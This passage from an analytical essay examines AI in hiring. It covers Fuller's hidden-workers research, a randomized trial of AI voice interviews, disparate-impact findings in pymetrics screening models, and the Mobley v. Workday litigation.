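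Many employers are poorly equipped for skills-based hiring. Stoller (2026) reports in *Skills-based hiring was an HR mantra. Execution never followed* that 53% of employers in a University of Phoenix survey said their organisations lacked standardised hiring practices. People outside human resources often make hiring decisions, and nearly one in five of them had received no interview training. According to TechIntelPro, a OneTen survey found that nearly half of hiring managers had no formal training in defining or assessing skills.

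### Whether generative AI opens jobs to people without credentials

Fuller told Silverthorne in February 2026 that generative AI could open roles to people without credentials. This argument is about who can do a job, not how employers find them. He added that companies would have to rethink how they recruit and train. In *AI’s Expertise Upheaval*, a MINDWORKS podcast, he separates "mastery" roles, which shrink as software takes over rules-based tasks, from "growth" roles, which expand as AI removes barriers to entry. For example, a shop manager who can't program might now build a stock-control tool by describing it to a language model, and become a plausible applicant for an operations job.

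The same change closes some jobs as it opens others, so the argument doesn't show that people without credentials will gain overall. The argument also depends on employers noticing who is good with AI. Marken and Malek Ash (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* that AI has already changed what about two in three employers want from entry-level recruits. But if interviewers almost never ask about AI, an applicant whose main advantage is skill with AI has little chance to show it, and the résumé still shows no degree.

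### Letting AI do the interviewing

One answer to poor interviews is to have software conduct them. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a field experiment on this by Brian Jabarian of Chicago Booth and Luca Henkel of Erasmus University Rotterdam, working with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

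Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after 30 days. About half of the firm's recruiters had expected retention to be worse. Chicago Booth Review also reports that, among people who started, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, which imply that starters stayed at about the same rate whoever interviewed them. The safer conclusion is that AI interviews got more people into jobs without raising early turnover.

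This is the strongest evidence here that AI can improve hiring, because random assignment rules out that the AI interviewed better applicants. It also uses one of the measures Fuller wants for recruiters, though 30 days is a short time. The result suggests that human interviewers had been missing people who would have lasted at least that long. Jabarian attributes the improvement to the AI drawing out more relevant information, which the recruiters then used. But the experiment tested interviews, not résumé matching, affirmative filters or skills taxonomies. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best, so the result may not carry over to technical sales.

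The form of the interview may matter as well. The voice agent held a conversation, and 80% of applicants who had a choice preferred it to a person. That preference is no evidence that applicants would accept an asynchronous interview, in which they submit answers online and nobody replies. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write that asynchronous interviews are replacing face-to-face ones, and they compared the asynchronous format with live online interviews in a field experiment with more than 3,000 applicants.

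### When applicants use AI too

Affirmative filters rely on what applicants write about themselves. Tailoring a résumé used to take time and some understanding of the work, so employers could learn a little about an applicant from a close match. Now a language model can rewrite any résumé in the words of any job advert within seconds. This could help the people Fuller worries about, since applicants who have the right skill but don't use the advert's wording can get past a keyword filter. It also helps people without the skill, and the employer can't tell the two groups apart from the text.

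There is less evidence on how much this has weakened résumés. The Interview Guys' *HBR* summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article from June 2026, based on interviews with 120 heads of recruiting and 6,380 recorded first-round screening sessions. The article concludes that companies risk choosing the people best at getting through the hiring process instead of those best able to do the job. It appears to be Saraf (2026), *AI Has Broken Hiring*, which two founders of MeetGinger, a seller of interview-screening software, helped to write. The sessions may show that polished applicants are hard to assess. To show that résumés now predict performance less well, researchers would need to compare how well applications from before and after people began writing them with AI predicted later performance at work.

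Even so, the problem affects some filters more than others. An employer can check a degree with the university and five years of technical sales with former employers. Another criterion that Fuller and colleagues suggest, "multiple experiences working in team settings", is much harder to check, and an applicant's AI can add that phrase to any résumé. Employers that want to hire for such skills will need to test them directly, and the standardised test in the Chicago experiment shows that this is possible even with tens of thousands of applicants.

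## Whether efficiency or bias explains who is excluded

Fuller told Roy in January 2022 that hiring software excludes so many people mainly because of "an excessive focus on efficiency", though he said other scholars had demonstrated instances of bias. In his account, a company describes its ideal candidate and sets the software to look for the closest match. It wants to consider as few people as possible, because each one adds to the time and cost of filling the job.

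Fuller's claim is about motives, but a rule can exclude one group far more than another whatever the motive. A warehouse that hires only people over 1.75 metres tall, because its shelves are high, will turn away most women and far fewer men, even if nobody there intends to exclude women. American lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a rule looks neutral but excludes members of a protected group more often than others. Regulators look for it with the "four-fifths rule". They divide a group's pass rate by the highest pass rate of any group, and investigate if the ratio is below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation. The employer can still defend the rule by showing that the job requires it. Intention plays no part in the test, so the filters could discriminate in this sense even if Fuller is right about why employers set them.

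### The people whom the rules remove

The six-month gap rule can stand in for reasons an employer couldn't lawfully give. Fuller's examples in Communications of the ACM include someone who has recovered from depression and someone whose difficult pregnancy required complete bed rest. An American employer that openly rejected either applicant for that reason would generally be breaking the law. The gap rule removes both without anyone at the company learning why they were away. An employer that wanted to avoid hiring mothers could also adopt the rule and defend it as a check on up-to-date skills, and an outsider couldn't tell that employer from one that only wanted a shorter list of applicants.

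The magazine overstates the problem when it says such applicants have no legal redress that is "possible or provable", since a disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. But such a claim is hard to bring in practice, because applicants rarely know the rule exists and have no figures on whom else it excluded.

Fuller has studied carers more closely than any other group. He and his colleagues returned to them in *Hidden Workers: The Case for Caregivers* (2024), which uses the surveys from 2020. Of the 4,470 former hidden workers who had since found jobs, 86% were the main carer for someone in their household, usually a child. About 32% of those caring for children had looked for work for more than six months without success, long enough to fail the gap rule even if they had started looking straight away.

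Whether a rule against carers also discriminates against women depends on which carers it excludes. Women were 59% of the people in the survey who cared for children and 53% of those who cared for adults, but only 19% of those who did both. Weighted by group size, women were about 54% of all carers surveyed. Only about 420 people did both kinds of care, and their answers are suspiciously uniform: 82% were aged 30 to 40, and 84% were their household's only earner. In the American government data that Fuller and colleagues used in 2021, about 2.8 million people worked part-time because of care duties, and roughly nine in ten were women. A filter that requires continuous full-time work would therefore affect women much more than the survey of carers suggests.

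The caregivers report is weaker evidence that software keeps carers out. Its summary describes three in four carers as applying for jobs for five years "to no avail", but everyone in this sample had a job when they answered. When asked what had held them back, carers pointed more to missing professional credentials than to résumé gaps, although they could only guess. They were also more likely to have turned down a job while unemployed (49%, against 33% of people without care duties), often because of the hours or because they doubted they could combine the job with caring. Neither efficient screening nor prejudice explains those refusals, and employers would have to change the jobs to prevent them.

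The rules exclude other groups in different ways. A soldier's spouse may have to leave a job each time the soldier is reassigned, so their résumé shows gaps and short stays. A veteran may have spent ten years repairing military vehicles without earning the civilian certificate that an employer requires. Efficiency explains both cases well, since the employer probably has nothing against either person and never looks past the gaps or the missing certificate.

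Efficiency explains the exclusion of people with convictions less well. An employer that filters on convictions usually means to exclude them because it regards them as a risk. Such a filter is also likely to have a disparate impact in the United States, where Black people are more likely than white people to have a criminal record.

Some of the employers' answers also suggest a reason other than haste for excluding people. In the 2021 report, 50% believed that hiring hidden workers would significantly increase their business risk, and 41% thought it could reduce profits. These are opinions about people, and a cheaper way of reading applications wouldn't change them. But they aren't clear proof of prejudice, because companies that sought more hidden workers were more worried.

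Few employers set out to recruit from these groups. Of those that targeted at least one kind of hidden worker, 26% targeted veterans, 23% carers, 21% relocating partners and 16% people with convictions. The caregivers report overstates how many employers target carers because it gives the 23% as a share of all employers.

### Five pitfalls, and the trouble with copying past success

Fuller and colleagues do treat biased software as a danger. The 2021 report has a list of five technology pitfalls, which they credit to Skyhive, a seller of skills software:

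- **Algorithms that nobody can audit.** Some deep-learning models make calculations too complex for anyone to follow, so even the developer can't explain or correct a bias.
- **Predicting success from past results.** If a company looks for people who resemble those who did well before, it will overlook people who could do well by another route.
- **Training on biased history.** Where men dominated a company, its records reflect that, and so will a model trained on them.
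- **Training on data that leave groups out.** LinkedIn, for example, may over-represent higher-skilled workers.
- **Generalising from unrepresentative results.** An employer might recruit a few hidden workers, get poor results and write off the whole group, when the real fault was a bad job description or an advert in the wrong place.

The first warning is a little too strong. By counting who passes, an auditor can discover that a model passes fewer women than men without understanding the calculation, though correcting the model may be much harder. A bigger problem for Fuller's explanation is that none of the five has much to do with efficiency, since a company with unlimited time and money for hiring could make every one of these mistakes.

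The second and third warnings also conflict with the report's advice to look for what successful current employees have in common. An invented example shows how that advice can go wrong. A company has 200 service engineers, 180 men and 20 women, and half of the men and half of the women do the job well. In this trade, 80% of men and 40% of women have an unbroken work history, which makes no difference to how well they do the job. The company then receives applications from 100 men and 100 women.

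| Group | Men with an unbroken history | Women with an unbroken history | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 successful engineers | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 76% |
| 100 less successful engineers | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 76% |
| 200 applicants | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% |

If the software compares the successful engineers with the applicants, it starts to favour an unbroken work history, because that is more common among the successful engineers (76% against 60%). But it is more common among them only because the company has mostly employed men. Filtering on it would pass 80% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of 0.5, and the company would gain nothing.

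Comparing the successful engineers with their less successful colleagues would have exposed the mistake, since the share is 76% in both groups. This comparison fails if the measure of success is unfair. If managers avoid promoting anyone who has taken a career break, an unbroken history does predict promotion. So the company also needs a measure that depends less on managers' opinions, such as how many repairs hold. It should also check the pass rates of men and women for each job before it uses the model.

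Even then, ten successful women are too few to show what success looks like among women, and the records don't include anyone the company turned away. To learn about those people, the company would have to hire some applicants the model scores badly and see how they do. Fuller and colleagues write that leaders can monitor their systems for bias, but don't go into this detail. Hiring low scorers on purpose is also the step an employer preoccupied with efficiency is least likely to take.

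### When nobody wrote the rule

Fuller blames bad screening on the specification rather than the code. His critics reply that a model trained on data can discriminate even when no one has specified a rule. According to Communications of the ACM, Manish Raghavan and colleagues at Cornell warned in 2020 that machine learning may find "relationships that we do not understand" and produce ethically problematic correlations. Raghavan said of the screening tool that favoured lacrosse players that the sport might correlate with teamwork, but could also correlate with gender and race. The software can't determine which of these makes lacrosse a useful predictor. Raghavan added that vendors treat their models as intellectual property and don't have to publish evidence that their assessments work, so outsiders can seldom check.

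Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had a rare chance to do so in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, because the assessment company pymetrics gave them data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as attention to risk and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". This is close to the faulty comparison in the engineers example, because the model learns how a company's staff differ from people in general rather than how its good staff differ from its poor ones.

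With all positions combined, the models met the four-fifths rule. They recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest ratio was 0.90. But American guidelines apply the rule job by job, and differences in one job can disappear in the total. The researchers tested each position separately and found a disparate impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black people. They found a disparate impact on Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

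Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers think the missing data make their figures too low. They had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so the gaps justify investigation but don't prove unlawful discrimination. The researchers also don't know what causes the gaps. In Stanford News' *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, co-author Dan Jurafsky says, "We can't fix a disparity if we don't know what's causing it."

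The same people also tended to fail repeatedly. Of applicants who tried for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Among those who tried for ten positions, 4% failed every time, again more than chance would predict. One reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so applying again gave the applicant little new chance to succeed. Bommasani and colleagues call such applicants "algorithmically blackballed", a phrase they borrow from Ifeoma Ajunwa, a legal scholar who has argued for audits of automated hiring.

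To see whether ordinary screening does the same, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection was no more common in that experiment than chance would predict. The comparison has limited value because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would fail repeatedly even if a different person read each application. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was shut out completely. But someone applying to a realistic range of jobs would need about 25 applications to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

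The racial gaps count against efficiency as a full explanation. No employer had set a filter for degrees or employment gaps in these games, and pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from every model. Fuller could fairly reply that choosing current employees as the pattern to match is itself a specification, and the kind of idealised candidate he complains about, but an employer reading through its settings would find no rule to delete. In the experiment with invented applications, Kline and colleagues found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions. A wish to find the closest match cheaply can't explain that, because a name doesn't indicate how well someone matches the job.

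Other findings fit Fuller's account. Pymetrics positions drew about 2,400 applications on average, so saving labour is a very plausible reason for employers to buy the product. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone meant to exclude Black or Asian applicants, and most positions showed no disparate impact on either group. The repeated rejections also resemble Fuller's description of capable people being overlooked by one employer after another, although the study can't show that the rejected applicants were capable. Efficiency seems to explain well why employers let software reject so many people, but it doesn't explain why the rejections fall more heavily on some groups.

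### What the law requires

The leading American case on whether a vendor's hiring software discriminated, *Mobley v. Workday*, is still undecided. Derek Mobley and others accuse the software company Workday of discriminating by race, age and disability, and claim its tools both reflect employers' biases and rely on biased training data, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In July 2026 the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal against a ruling that allows disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, though in June she had let the company withhold its own bias-testing data. On November 10 Workday asked her to break up the age group and refuse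 wider class actions, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge"; the hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A 2025 executive order has also put disparate-impact law itself under pressure. In the European Union, the AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed the resulting duties to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

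When Roy asked Fuller what governments should do, he proposed more money for training, affordable childcare and incentives for companies to create programmes for hidden workers. None of his proposals dealt with hiring software. The 2021 report mentions regulators mainly to say that their rules can keep hidden workers out of jobs, and it encourages employers to point out where that happens.
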